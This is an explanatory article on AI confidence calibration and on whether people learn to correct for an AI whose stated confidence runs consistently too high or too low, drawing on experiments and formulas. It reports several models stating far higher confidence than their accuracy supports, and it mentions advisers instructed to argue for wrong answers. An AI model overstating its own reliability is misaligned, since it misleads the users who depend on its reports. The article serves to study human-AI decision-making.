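# Can people learn to correct for an AI whose stated confidence is consistently too high or too low?

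## What does it mean for an AI's stated confidence to be consistently too high or too low?

Many AI systems show the user a confidence score, the probability that the system gives to its own answer being right. A chatbot may reply that it is 90% sure, and an image classifier may print 0.84 beside its label. The score should help the user decide when to act on the answer and when to check it. Suppose someone sees "90% sure" on a hundred answers over a few months, and only 77 turn out right. The score is consistently too high, so a user who had noticed this could read "90%" as "a bit better than three in four". In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people learn such a correction from experience and how much of the gap they remove. The 200 participants judged AI answers from the confidence score and found out after each judgement whether the AI had been right.

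Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured a case similar to the imaginary user's. AI models answered 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence score of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5, and got 83% of them right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 97 of its answers in that range, averaging 94.5, and got 95% of those right. Someone who switched between the two would see similar scores on these answers, but GPT-5.6 Sol's would be wrong more often. The test was small, and Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had rejected some right answers because of their wording, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy may be narrower than these figures suggest.

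### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of the answers a calibrated AI gives at 80%, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other level:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

An overconfident AI is right less often than its stated confidence implies, and an underconfident AI is right more often. The table shows how many answers out of 100 are right at each of four levels of stated confidence, for three invented systems.

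| Stated confidence | Calibrated | Overconfident | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 27 | 73 |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 80 |
| 75% | 75 | 52 | 89 |
| 90% | 90 | 77 | 96 |

Calibration is a property of a long run of answers. A perfectly calibrated AI still gets one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence wrong, so a single confident mistake is very weak evidence of overconfidence. Ten answers can also be too few to reveal a problem. The overconfident system in the table gets at least nine right in about 29% of runs of ten 90% answers, and a user who saw one of those runs would have no reason to suspect it of overconfidence.

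Users may not read an AI's confidence score as a frequency. Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found through interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment that people interpret AI confidence in diverse and ambiguous ways. So a person who misjudges an AI's reliability may have a wrong idea of the system, or may just take "90%" to mean something other than being right 90% of the time.

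The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin, take the distance between the average stated confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. Then average the distances, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|$$

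Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. For example, an AI might give 100 answers that fall into two bins. It stated 90% confidence in 60 of them, and 45 of those (75%) were right, a gap of 0.15. It stated 60% confidence in the other 40, and 20 of those (50%) were right, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points.

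If 28 of the 40 answers in the lower bin were right and everything else stayed the same, that bin would be underconfident by 0.10 instead of overconfident by 0.10, but the ECE would still be 0.13. A user who wants to know which way to correct also needs a signed measure. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses average confidence minus accuracy, which is 13 points in the first version of the example and 5 in the second.

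A confidence score can have a low ECE and still not be useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system has an ECE of zero if it attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. If it is right 70% of the time and states 70% every time, it is calibrated, but nobody can tell from the score which answers to check. The score lacks sensitivity, which is how well it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever its calibration.

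### Errors that a user could undo

For someone learning a correction, the size of the error may matter less than whether the AI's scores still rise with its true chance of being right. When they do, the miscalibration is called monotone, even though the scores are wrong as probabilities. Both biased columns of the table show this pattern. The user can keep the AI's ordering of its answers and only has to change the probability attached to each confidence level.

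Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give an extreme real example in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. An audit left 87 usable problems. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its success rate mostly rose with its stated probability, from about 5% for problems it had put in the fifties or sixties to 18% in the seventies and 38% in the eighties, though it failed to solve the single problem at 90%. These percentages are rough because they rest on nine successes, but a mathematician who had seen them would know to treat a score in the low eighties as roughly a two-in-five chance, and which problems to give the model first. *Uncertainty Decomposition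 for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI agents, whose stated confidence was higher than their success rates but still useful for ranking.

Engineers routinely relabel a system's confidence scores to correct them. Li and Steyvers (2025) note in their earlier paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, that a mapping fitted after training can often repair calibration, while improving sensitivity typically requires changes to the architecture or the training. A person who learns to discount an overconfident AI is making the same kind of correction in their head, with the same limit, because relabelling a score can't add information it didn't contain.

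An AI's stated confidence is reversed when higher confidence means a lower chance of being right. For example, an AI might be right 10% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and 90% of the time when it states 10%. These scores contain as much information as they would if their order were correct, but subtracting 20 points from each one leaves them in the wrong order. The user has to reverse the scale instead, reading 90% as 10%.

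An AI's stated confidence can also be unrelated to whether its answers are correct, in which case no correction will make it informative. The best a user can do is learn how often the AI is right overall and ignore the number beside each answer.

Both of these last two patterns, reversed and empty scores, can occur in current models. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers. The youngest writer wrote the most formal answer, so the style was misleading. For five of the six models, stated confidence had either no correlation with correctness or an inverse one. One of them, DeepSeek V4, averaged 88% confidence and was right 23% of the time when it saw the answers without any context, while guessing would be right a third of the time. Lee used only three texts and picked them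 because they mislead, so the result doesn't show how often these patterns occur.

### Log-odds

A stable bias is easier to describe in log-odds than in percentages. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% is about 1, 88% is about 2, and 27% is about −1. The scale has no floor or ceiling, and a step of one unit covers many percentage points near 50% and few near 0% or 100%. The accuracy of the overconfident system in the table falls short of its stated confidence by 23 points at 50%, 24 at 60% and 13 at 90%, but in log-odds the gap is about one unit at all three levels.

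Every entry in the overconfident column is one unit of log-odds below the stated confidence, and every entry in the underconfident column is one unit above. A user who learned that shift could correct any stated confidence, including levels they had never seen.

In another kind of stable bias, the real log-odds are a constant multiple of the stated ones. If the multiple is two, a stated 73% means 88%, a stated 27% means 12%, and a stated 50% is accurate. Scores other than 50% are too close to 50%, so the user should read them as more extreme. Reversed confidence is the case where the multiple is negative.

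### How well calibrated current models are

In 2026 measurements, language models' stated confidence is too high more often than too low, and the size of the error varies widely with the model and the questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench* and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and for GPT-5 at its standard setting, against 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Errors are larger on harder or less familiar material. For the ten most accurate models on the September 2026 leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level questions, the listed calibration errors range from 20 to 57 points, down from above 80 when the test first appeared. The leaderboard uses a variant of ECE that gives large gaps extra weight, and it doesn't list an error for every model.

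*MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions rooted in particular languages and cultures, found that most of the models tested were right only 20% to 50% of the time even when their stated confidence exceeded 90%. The best calibrated model still had an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 34 percentage points.

The same model can also be underconfident on some questions. Michael and colleagues tested eleven somewhat older models, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across all the question sets. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, and stated the probability that the guess would fall within a given number of years. For a one-year margin, they averaged 34% confidence when the true chance was under 10%. For a twenty-year margin, they averaged 81% when the true chance was 92%. Psychologists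 have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes too little with difficulty, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

In log-odds, the models' average scores ran from roughly −0.7 to 1.4, while the true values ran from −2.2 to 2.4, so the scores were too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A user would need to spread the scores out more than shift them all in one direction. Someone who learned to subtract a fixed amount on the hard questions would make the scores on the easy ones less accurate. "Consistently overconfident" therefore describes an AI on a particular mix of questions, and a correction learned on one mix may not fit another.

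### Learning from prediction errors

Reinforcement-style learning, an idea from psychology, is one way a person could learn a correction without keeping a tally. After each outcome, the person shifts their belief by some fraction of the prediction error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the probability they had given to the AI being right.

Suppose a user starts out believing the overconfident AI's "90%". When an answer at that level is right, the error is 1 − 0.90 = +0.10, and when one is wrong, it is 0 − 0.90 = −0.90. If the user adjusts the belief by a tenth of the error each time, a right answer raises it to 0.91 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.81. This AI is right on 77% of such answers, so the average error is 0.77 × 0.10 − 0.23 × 0.90 = −0.13, and the belief drifts down. It settles around 0.77, where the upward and downward steps cancel out on average,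 though each new answer still moves it a little. The user doesn't need to know any statistics or remember anything except the current belief.

The word "reinforcement" suggests learning from reward, which can be misleading here. In the textbook case, a gambler chooses between two slot machines and learns only about the one they play. Some AI users are in the same position. If they reject an answer marked 55% confident and do the work themselves, they find out how their own work turned out but may never learn whether the AI was right. If they were too suspicious of such scores to begin with, they get no evidence that would change their mind.

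Participants in *Learning to Trust* had an easier task. They saw the AI's answer and its score, judged the answer "Correct" or "Wrong", and immediately learned whether their judgement was right. Because there were only two options, this feedback always revealed whether the AI was right, even to participants who had rejected its answer. Participants also earned one cent for each correct judgement, but Li and Steyvers base their model of learning on the prediction error, which is the AI's revealed correctness minus the probability the participant had expected. A participant who correctly judges a 90% answer wrong gains a cent, but the prediction error is negative, so their belief in the AI's 90% answers should fall further.

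Learning how to interpret a confidence score also takes more than reacting to a result. Augenstein reports an experiment with 5,151 participants in which confidence indicators influenced first impressions of an AI response, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the response was correct. That is reasonable, since they no longer needed the score to judge that response. To correct for a biased AI, though, people have to use that result when judging the next "90%", before they know whether the new response is correct.

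## How much would a consistent bias cost someone who knew about it?

A consistent bias does no harm to someone who knows exactly what it is, as long as the AI's stated confidence still rises with its true chance of being right. A person who reads an overconfident AI's "90%" as 77% does as well as they would if the AI had stated 77%. The bias hurts only people who take the stated confidence at face value, and they could recover the whole loss by learning the correction.

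Knowing the bias is enough to correct for it because the answers stay in the same order. A right answer that scored higher than a wrong one before the bias still scores higher afterwards. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting imperfect measurements, uses this to prove that a strictly monotone change to a score doesn't change its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is a common measure of sensitivity, defined as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

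The word "strictly" matters because a bias that turned every score above 80% into 100% would merge answers that a user could previously tell apart, and nobody could separate them again. Rounding has the same effect on a smaller scale.

For a yes-or-no decision, the user needs to know only one point on the mapping from stated confidence to true chance. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that any cut-off on the corrected scores matches some cut-off on the original ones. If the AI's scores are one unit of log-odds too high, someone who wants to accept every answer with at least an even chance of being right can accept those with a stated confidence of 73% or more.

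Claude Opus 4.6 has a bias that a user could correct for. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found it underconfident on all four kinds of question in their test, from spatial puzzles to questions whose answers no model could have known. Its confidence scores still clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What no correction can repair

Low sensitivity, where stated confidence does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, is a different problem from poor calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The calibration is terrible, but anyone who knew the pattern could tell right from wrong every time. An AI that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has perfect calibration but no sensitivity.

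Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a formula that separates the two problems. Let $S$ be the stated confidence, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $C$ be the real share of right answers among those with the same score, and $Q$ the real chance of being right given everything the AI had to go on. The average squared error of the scores then has three parts:

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = E[(S-C)^2] + E[(C-Q)^2] + E[Q(1-Q)]$$

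The first part is miscalibration, the second is information that the AI had but the score leaves out, and the third is uncertainty that would remain even if the score used all of that information. In one example, half the cases have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, but the score is 50% for all of them. Miscalibration contributes nothing to the error, the missing information contributes 0.16, and the remaining uncertainty contributes 0.09, for a total of 0.25. With the 100%-or-99% pattern, if half of the answers are right, the average squared error is 0.49, almost twice as large, but all of it is miscalibration. A user who knows the mapping can replace $S$ with $C$, which removes the miscalibration and leaves the other two parts.

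Language models' scores often separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed studies of factual question answering, with models including GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and found AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. A user who wanted to bring the errors down to 5% would have to throw away 52% of the right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, they would still lose about 28%. Learning to correct for bias wouldn't help this user, because the model's scores are already well calibrated.

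### A model of where the scores come from

To work out what a bias costs, one needs some assumption about how the scores vary. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers borrow one from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise. The AI is right with probability $\theta$. The log-odds of its stated confidence, $x$, follow one bell curve when the answer is right and another when it is wrong, with different means but the same spread $\sigma$:

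$$x \mid \text{right} \sim N(\mu_1, \sigma^2), \qquad x \mid \text{wrong} \sim N(\mu_0, \sigma^2)$$

Sensitivity depends on how far apart the two means are, measured in spreads:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If a bias adds one unit of log-odds to every score, both means go up by one, so $d$ and the AUC stay the same. If a bias doubles every log-odds value, the gap and the spread both double, so $d$ again stays the same.

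The true chance that an answer is right follows from Bayes' rule. Start with the AI's overall log-odds of being right, then add the evidence from the score, which depends on how much more often right answers get that score than wrong ones do. For two bell curves with the same spread, this evidence is a straight line in $x$ that crosses zero at the midpoint of the means, $m = (\mu_1+\mu_0)/2$:

$$\text{true log-odds} = \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\,(x-m)$$

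Now suppose that the person can also answer the question themselves, and is right with probability $c_h$. They should switch to the AI's answer when its chance of being right passes their own. Setting the true log-odds equal to the log-odds of $c_h$ and solving for $x$ gives the switch point:

$$x^* = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\left[\log\frac{c_h}{1-c_h} - \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right]$$

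People should switch at a higher score if they are good at the task, and can switch at a lower one if the AI is more accurate. A bias that shifts every score also shifts $m$, so the switch point moves by the same amount. If the person can only call the AI's answer right or wrong, $c_h$ is 50%, because "wrong" becomes the better call once the AI's chance of being right drops below half.

### The cost of taking the scores at face value

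In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers set up an AI that was right half the time, with a spread of 0.5 and means 2 units apart, so $d$ is 4 and the AUC is about 0.998. Because the log-odds of 50% are 0 and 2 divided by 0.5² is 8, the true log-odds of being right are $8(x-m)$.

The table compares two people who judge these answers right or wrong. The perfect reader knows the mapping and uses the best acceptance threshold. The face-value reader accepts anything above 50%.

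| AI | Mean log-odds when right, wrong | Best threshold | Perfect reader | Face-value reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1, −1 | 50% | 97% | 97% |
| Overconfident | 2, 0 | 73% | 97% | 75% |
| Underconfident | 0, −2 | 27% | 97% | 75% |
| Reversed | −1, 1 | 50%, accepting scores below it | 97% | 2% |

The 97% for a perfect reader comes from Li and Steyvers. Under their model, the figure is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, before they round the scores to the nearest 10%, which lowers it by at most about a percentage point. They print the two shifted thresholds as 0.75 and 0.25, but the exact values are 0.73 and 0.27. The figures for taking the scores at face value follow from the same settings, before rounding.

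The face-value reader accepts nearly all of the overconfident AI's right answers, but also half of its wrong ones, because the wrong answers have scores centred on 50%. With the underconfident AI, the right answers have scores centred on 50%, so this reader rejects half of them. With the reversed AI, the reader does far worse than they would by guessing at random.

The loss also depends on the size of the shift. Someone who took the AI's confidence at face value would score 92% if the shift were half as large (0.5 units of log-odds), and 51% if it were twice as large. Partial corrections help a lot. Someone who moved their threshold for the overconfident AI only halfway, from 50% to 62%, would score 92%, recovering about three quarters of what they lose to the bias.

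Decision theorists call this loss swap regret. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give the example of someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%. If the forecasts are calibrated, this person has no swap regret, because no other response to any of the forecasts would have been better on average. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that the loss equals the gain from calibrating the forecasts. So a user of the overconfident AI would gain the same 20 or so points whether an engineer corrected the scores or the user learned what they meant.

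Becoming generally more suspicious of the AI wouldn't be enough to recover those points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few AI answers, from discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong ones. The framework is for people who choose between their own answer and the AI's, but the same split works here. The face-value reader accepts 75% of the overconfident AI's answers, when 50% would be best. These are the 75% most likely to be right, so all the loss is reliance loss. The reader has to reject the accepted answers with the lowest scores, because two thirds of the accepted answers are right and rejecting more at random would make things worse. With the reversed AI, the face-value reader accepts the right number of answers, but almost all of them are wrong,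 so all the loss is discrimination loss.

Even the unshifted AI in this example isn't calibrated, because its scores are much too close to 50%. When it states 73%, $x$ is 1 and the true log-odds are 8, so the answer is right more than 99.9% of the time. When it states 60%, it is right about 96% of the time. This does no harm when people only have to judge answers right or wrong, because the scores are on the correct side of 50%. But someone who had to be 95% sure before acting should accept any answer with a stated confidence above 59%. If they took the scores literally, they would wait for a stated 95%, which this AI almost never gives.

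The overconfident AI, too, is overconfident only when it states a confidence below about 76%. Its confidence averages about 69% while it is right half the time, but when it states 80%, it is right about 96% of the time.

The example probably overstates the usual effect of a bias. Li and Steyvers separated the means widely to help people learn, and the scores have so little spread that a shift of one unit pushes half the wrong answers past the 50% mark. Another AI might be right half the time, have an AUC of 0.85 (the top of the range that Yona and colleagues report), and be calibrated except that someone had added one unit of log-odds to all its scores. A reader who knew the mapping perfectly would judge 77% of its answers correctly, and one who took its confidence at face value would judge 72% correctly. With an AUC of 0.70, the figures would be 64% and 56%. In these cases the bias lowers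 the reader's accuracy by five to eight points. The AI's lack of sensitivity lowers it much more, since even a reader who knew the mapping perfectly would misjudge between 23% and 36% of the answers.

### What people gain from a more sensitive score

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers also tested how much people benefit from sensitivity. They recruited 110 people online and gave each of them one of five AI assistants. On each of 100 trials, participants watched a three-second animation of falling dots in four colours, with 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, and picked the most common colour. They rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their own answer. At the end of the trial they learned the correct colour.

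Four of the assistants were right 66% of the time and differed only in AUC. The fifth was right 55% of the time, about as often as the participants were without help, but had a very high AUC. The last column of the table shows the best result the model predicts for someone who has that group's unaided accuracy and knows exactly what the scores mean.

| AI accuracy | AUC | Participants before advice | Participants after advice | Predicted best |
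|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The predictions come from Li and Steyvers's formula for the accuracy of a person who switches at the best point:

$$c_h\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{1}{d}\left[\log\frac{c_h}{1-c_h} - \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right] - \frac{d}{2}$$

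The first bracket is the share of questions on which the AI's score is below the switch point, so the person keeps their own answer. The last term is the share on which the score is above the switch point and the AI is right. The means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ appear only through $d$, so a shift the person knows about does not change the best accuracy they can reach.

The formula treats people as equally confident in all their own answers. Someone who knows which of their answers are more likely to be wrong could do better than it predicts, though the one-point difference in the first row is too small to be evidence of this in groups of 21 to 23 people. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers tested a version that lets the person's confidence vary. They combined the answers of people and image classifiers in 4,000 simulated pairings, using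 a rule based on how accurate each was at each level of confidence. The predicted and simulated accuracies correlated at 0.92.

With the AI's accuracy held at 66%, raising the AUC of its confidence scores from 0.50 to 0.99 increased participants' final accuracy from 67% to 78%. If the scores had separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly (an AUC of 1), participants could have accepted all of the AI's right answers and used their own for the rest. Their unaided accuracy was 53%, so their final accuracy would have been 66% + 0.53 × 34%, or about 84%. About two points of the six-point gap between 78% and 84% are due to the AUC being slightly below 1, and the other four are due to how participants used the scores.

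The less accurate AI with the sensitive score also helped people more than three of the more accurate ones did. Compared with its users, people whose AI was right 66% of the time had about half the odds of a correct final answer if its AUC was 0.50, and about three quarters of the odds if its AUC was 0.89. Participants had to work out what the scores meant from the feedback, but they still got within about four points of the predicted best with every AI. However, Li and Steyvers varied how informative the scores were in this experiment, and didn't deliberately make them consistently too high or too low.

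## Do people learn to correct the bias when they are told each time whether the AI was right?

People learn to correct the bias quickly, at least when the AI's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers built AIs whose stated confidence was consistently too high or too low. People who saw these scores correctly judged whether the AI was right in only 55% to 62% of their first ten trials. By the last ten of 50 trials, they were correct 87% or 88% of the time, about the same as people whose AI had no such bias.

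### The task

Li and Steyvers recruited 200 paid participants through the website Prolific and divided them into four groups. The first group, the baseline, saw the unshifted AI from the previous section. The second saw the overconfident version, the third saw the underconfident version, and the fourth saw reversed confidence, which many in that group never learned to interpret.

Each trial began with a one-second display of dots. The AI then gave its answer about the dots and a confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged the answer, got feedback at once, and earned one cent for each correct judgement. The 50 trials took about nine minutes.

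The dot counts were equal, even though the task looked like a test of eyesight, so studying the display could not help people judge whether the AI was right. If the dots had held a clue, people might have improved by getting better at counting, and their accuracy would have reflected both that skill and what they had learned about the score.

The AI was also right half the time in every group, so participants would score 50% whether they accepted every answer or rejected every answer. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, they could have scored 80% by accepting every answer without reading the confidence scores. In this study, anyone who did reliably better than 50% must have been using those scores.

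### What the scores really meant

The participants had an easier mapping to learn than the word "overconfident" suggests. The table, calculated from Li and Steyvers's settings, shows how often the overconfident AI gave each confidence score and how often it was right when it did.

| Stated confidence | Share of all answers | Share of these that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or 100% | 35% | nearly all |
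| 80% | 14% | 95% |
| 70% | 6% | 26% |
| 60% | 12% | 1% |
| 50% | 16% | almost none |
| 40% or less | 17% | almost none |

For the overconfident AI, the best rule is to accept answers marked 80% or more and reject the rest. For the underconfident AI, the table is a mirror image, and the best rule is to accept answers marked 30% or more. So an answer marked 60% was almost certainly wrong from the overconfident AI and almost certainly right from the underconfident one.

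Participants could learn nearly everything there was to learn by noticing that the AI's answers kept turning out wrong when its stated confidence was in the 50s or 60s, and right when it was in the 80s or 90s. They did not need to learn six separate probabilities.

### How much participants improved

This table compares participants' accuracy with that of the previous section's face-value and perfect readers.

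| Group | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 | Face-value reader | Perfect reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 97% | 97% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 75% | 97% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 75% | 97% |

In the first ten trials, people judged only 62% of the standard AI's answers correctly, which may be the most surprising figure. They could have judged 97% correctly by taking its scores at face value, so most of them weren't doing that.

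Some participants may have trusted their own impression of the dots and called the AI right when it agreed with them. That would have been reasonable, since they couldn't have known that the counts were equal, but it would have given them 50% accuracy. Others may have doubted that the AI's confidence score meant anything. Much of what all three groups learned was that the score was worth using at all, since the standard group gained 24 points with no bias to correct.

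Participants who worked with the overconfident AI came to accept more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Early on, they accepted 62% of the wrong answers and judged 55% of all answers correctly, so they must have accepted about 72% of the right ones. By the last ten trials, they accepted 92% of the right answers and 19% of the wrong ones.

If they had merely become more suspicious of the AI, both rates would have fallen. Instead, hits rose while false alarms dropped by more than two thirds. The usual measure of this separation is d′ ("d-prime"), which converts each rate to a position on a standard bell curve and takes the difference:

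$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

A d′ of 0 means that someone accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The rates above give the overconfident group a d′ of about 0.3 in the early trials and 2.3 in the late ones, compared with 4 for someone who read the unrounded scores perfectly. Li and Steyvers found that d′ improved significantly in every group. Calibration error also fell, which means that people's judgements matched the AI's real accuracy more closely.

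The rise in d′ is not in itself evidence that people corrected the bias, because d′ mostly measures how consistently they used the score. Someone who took the overconfident scores at face value with perfect consistency would already have a d′ of 4, but would be using the wrong acceptance threshold. Correcting the threshold would make them more accurate without changing d′.

### How much of the improvement was correction

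The best evidence is that the overconfident group ended at 87% and the underconfident group at 88%, when reading the score at face value gives 75%. People can't do that well just by learning that high scores are better than low ones. They also have to move their dividing line away from 50%.

Rounding weakens this argument a little. About 31% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers were displayed with a confidence of exactly 50%, which gives someone who takes the number at face value no reason to accept or reject them. That person would score 75% by tossing a coin each time, but 83% if they happened to reject all of them, without having learned anything about the bias. Someone in the underconfident group could have gained in the same way by accepting every answer marked 50%. Compared with people who took the numbers at face value and guessed this way, the two groups' lead shrinks to four or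 five points.

Even the lucky face-value reader accepts 34% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, because the AI marked that share at 60% confidence or higher. The participants accepted 19%, so at least some of them rejected answers that the AI had marked as more likely right than wrong.

A fair comparison also has to allow for people's mistakes. Even at the end, the standard group scored 11 points below its face-value benchmark, though its AI was unbiased. If random guessing caused this shortfall, people would have had to guess on about 23% of trials. Someone who guessed that often and otherwise took the overconfident AI's stated confidence at face value would score only about 69%, or 75% if they also happened to reject the AI's answer whenever it stated 50% confidence. The group with the overconfident AI scored 87%, so correcting the bias probably raised its score by something like 12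 to 18 points.

By the end, the bias seems to have hurt people's performance very little. All three groups finished within two points of each other, and about ten points below a perfect reader. If the biased groups had corrected only half of the shift, they would probably have trailed the standard group, but they didn't. With around 50 people in each group, though, a real difference of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

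There is one small sign that the overconfident group hadn't quite finished learning to correct the bias. About 70% of its remaining errors were wrong answers that people accepted, which is the mistake an overconfident AI encourages. But people may lean towards accepting an AI's answers whether or not it is overconfident. In the first ten trials, this group accepted about two thirds of all answers, and the underconfident group, which a lean towards accepting would have helped, started seven points ahead.

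A similar tendency appears in experiments without confidence scores. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with AI advisers instructed to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right advisers 67% of the time and the consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Their reliance tended to start high and fall when an adviser proved wrong, while a good record did little to raise it.

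The averages don't show how evenly the learning was spread. A group would average 87% if everyone misread an occasional answer, but also if about four in five people read every answer correctly and the rest were still guessing. More practice might help the first group, while a plain explanation of the score might help the guessers in the second.

### When people have an answer of their own

Participants in *Learning to Trust* had only the AI's confidence score to judge by. Outside the lab, a doctor or programmer usually has an opinion too, and has to weigh the AI's confidence against their own. Li and Steyvers list this difference among the limits of their experiment.

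Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) studied this harder task in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. In their first experiment, 46 people watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, estimated its direction and stated how likely they were to be within 10 degrees of the truth. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, gave a final estimate, and learned the true direction. Each person worked with seven advisers in turn, completing 54 trials with each.

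Two of these advisers differed from the participant only in average confidence, which was 20 points higher for one and 20 points lower for the other. Participants averaged 69% confidence but were right 46% of the time, so the more confident adviser was far too confident, while the less confident one was close to calibrated rather than underconfident. Both were about as accurate as the participant, and neither deserved more weight than the other.

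Zonca and colleagues measured an adviser's influence by how far participants moved from their own estimate toward the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two. An influence of 0 means the participant kept their own answer, and 1 means they adopted the adviser's. The study's statistical model, fitted across all seven advisers, lets us work out how much of an adviser's habitual confidence people discounted.

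Participants removed about 45% of the effect of the adviser's habitual confidence, while the researchers' model of an ideal learner, given the same feedback, removed about 80%. The adviser's influence on participants rose by 0.51 for each unit (100 percentage points) by which it was more confident than the participant on a particular trial, and fell by 0.23 for each unit by which it was more confident on average. Completely discounting its habitual confidence would have required a fall of 0.51, so the participants' share is 0.23/0.51.

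So people corrected in the right direction but only about halfway, much less than the near-complete correction in *Learning to Trust*. Lack of practice probably wasn't the reason, because participants' behaviour had mostly settled by the end of the first third of each block (about 18 trials), and the figures above exclude those trials.

Having their own opinion seems to have been part of the problem. On average, people moved only 36% of the way towards the adviser's opinion, although moving halfway would have been reasonable because they and the adviser were equally accurate. They also gave the adviser's confidence on each trial much less weight than the ideal learner did, but used their own confidence almost as well as the ideal learner.

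The incomplete correction lowered their accuracy only a little, however. Their final accuracy was three points below the ideal learner's with the overconfident adviser, a gap small enough to be chance, and four points below with the less confident adviser. The gap was much larger, 12 points, with an adviser who was more accurate than they were and whom they didn't follow closely enough.

The confidence scores in this experiment were also much less informative. The advisers whose confidence was shifted had the same sensitivity as the participants, whose confidence had a correlation of only about 0.23 with being right. Under the two-bell-curve model from the previous section, that correlation corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.63, compared with 0.998 in *Learning to Trust*. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much of the weaker correction came from the less informative scores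 and how much from people's attachment to their own answers.

### Would it work with an ordinary AI?

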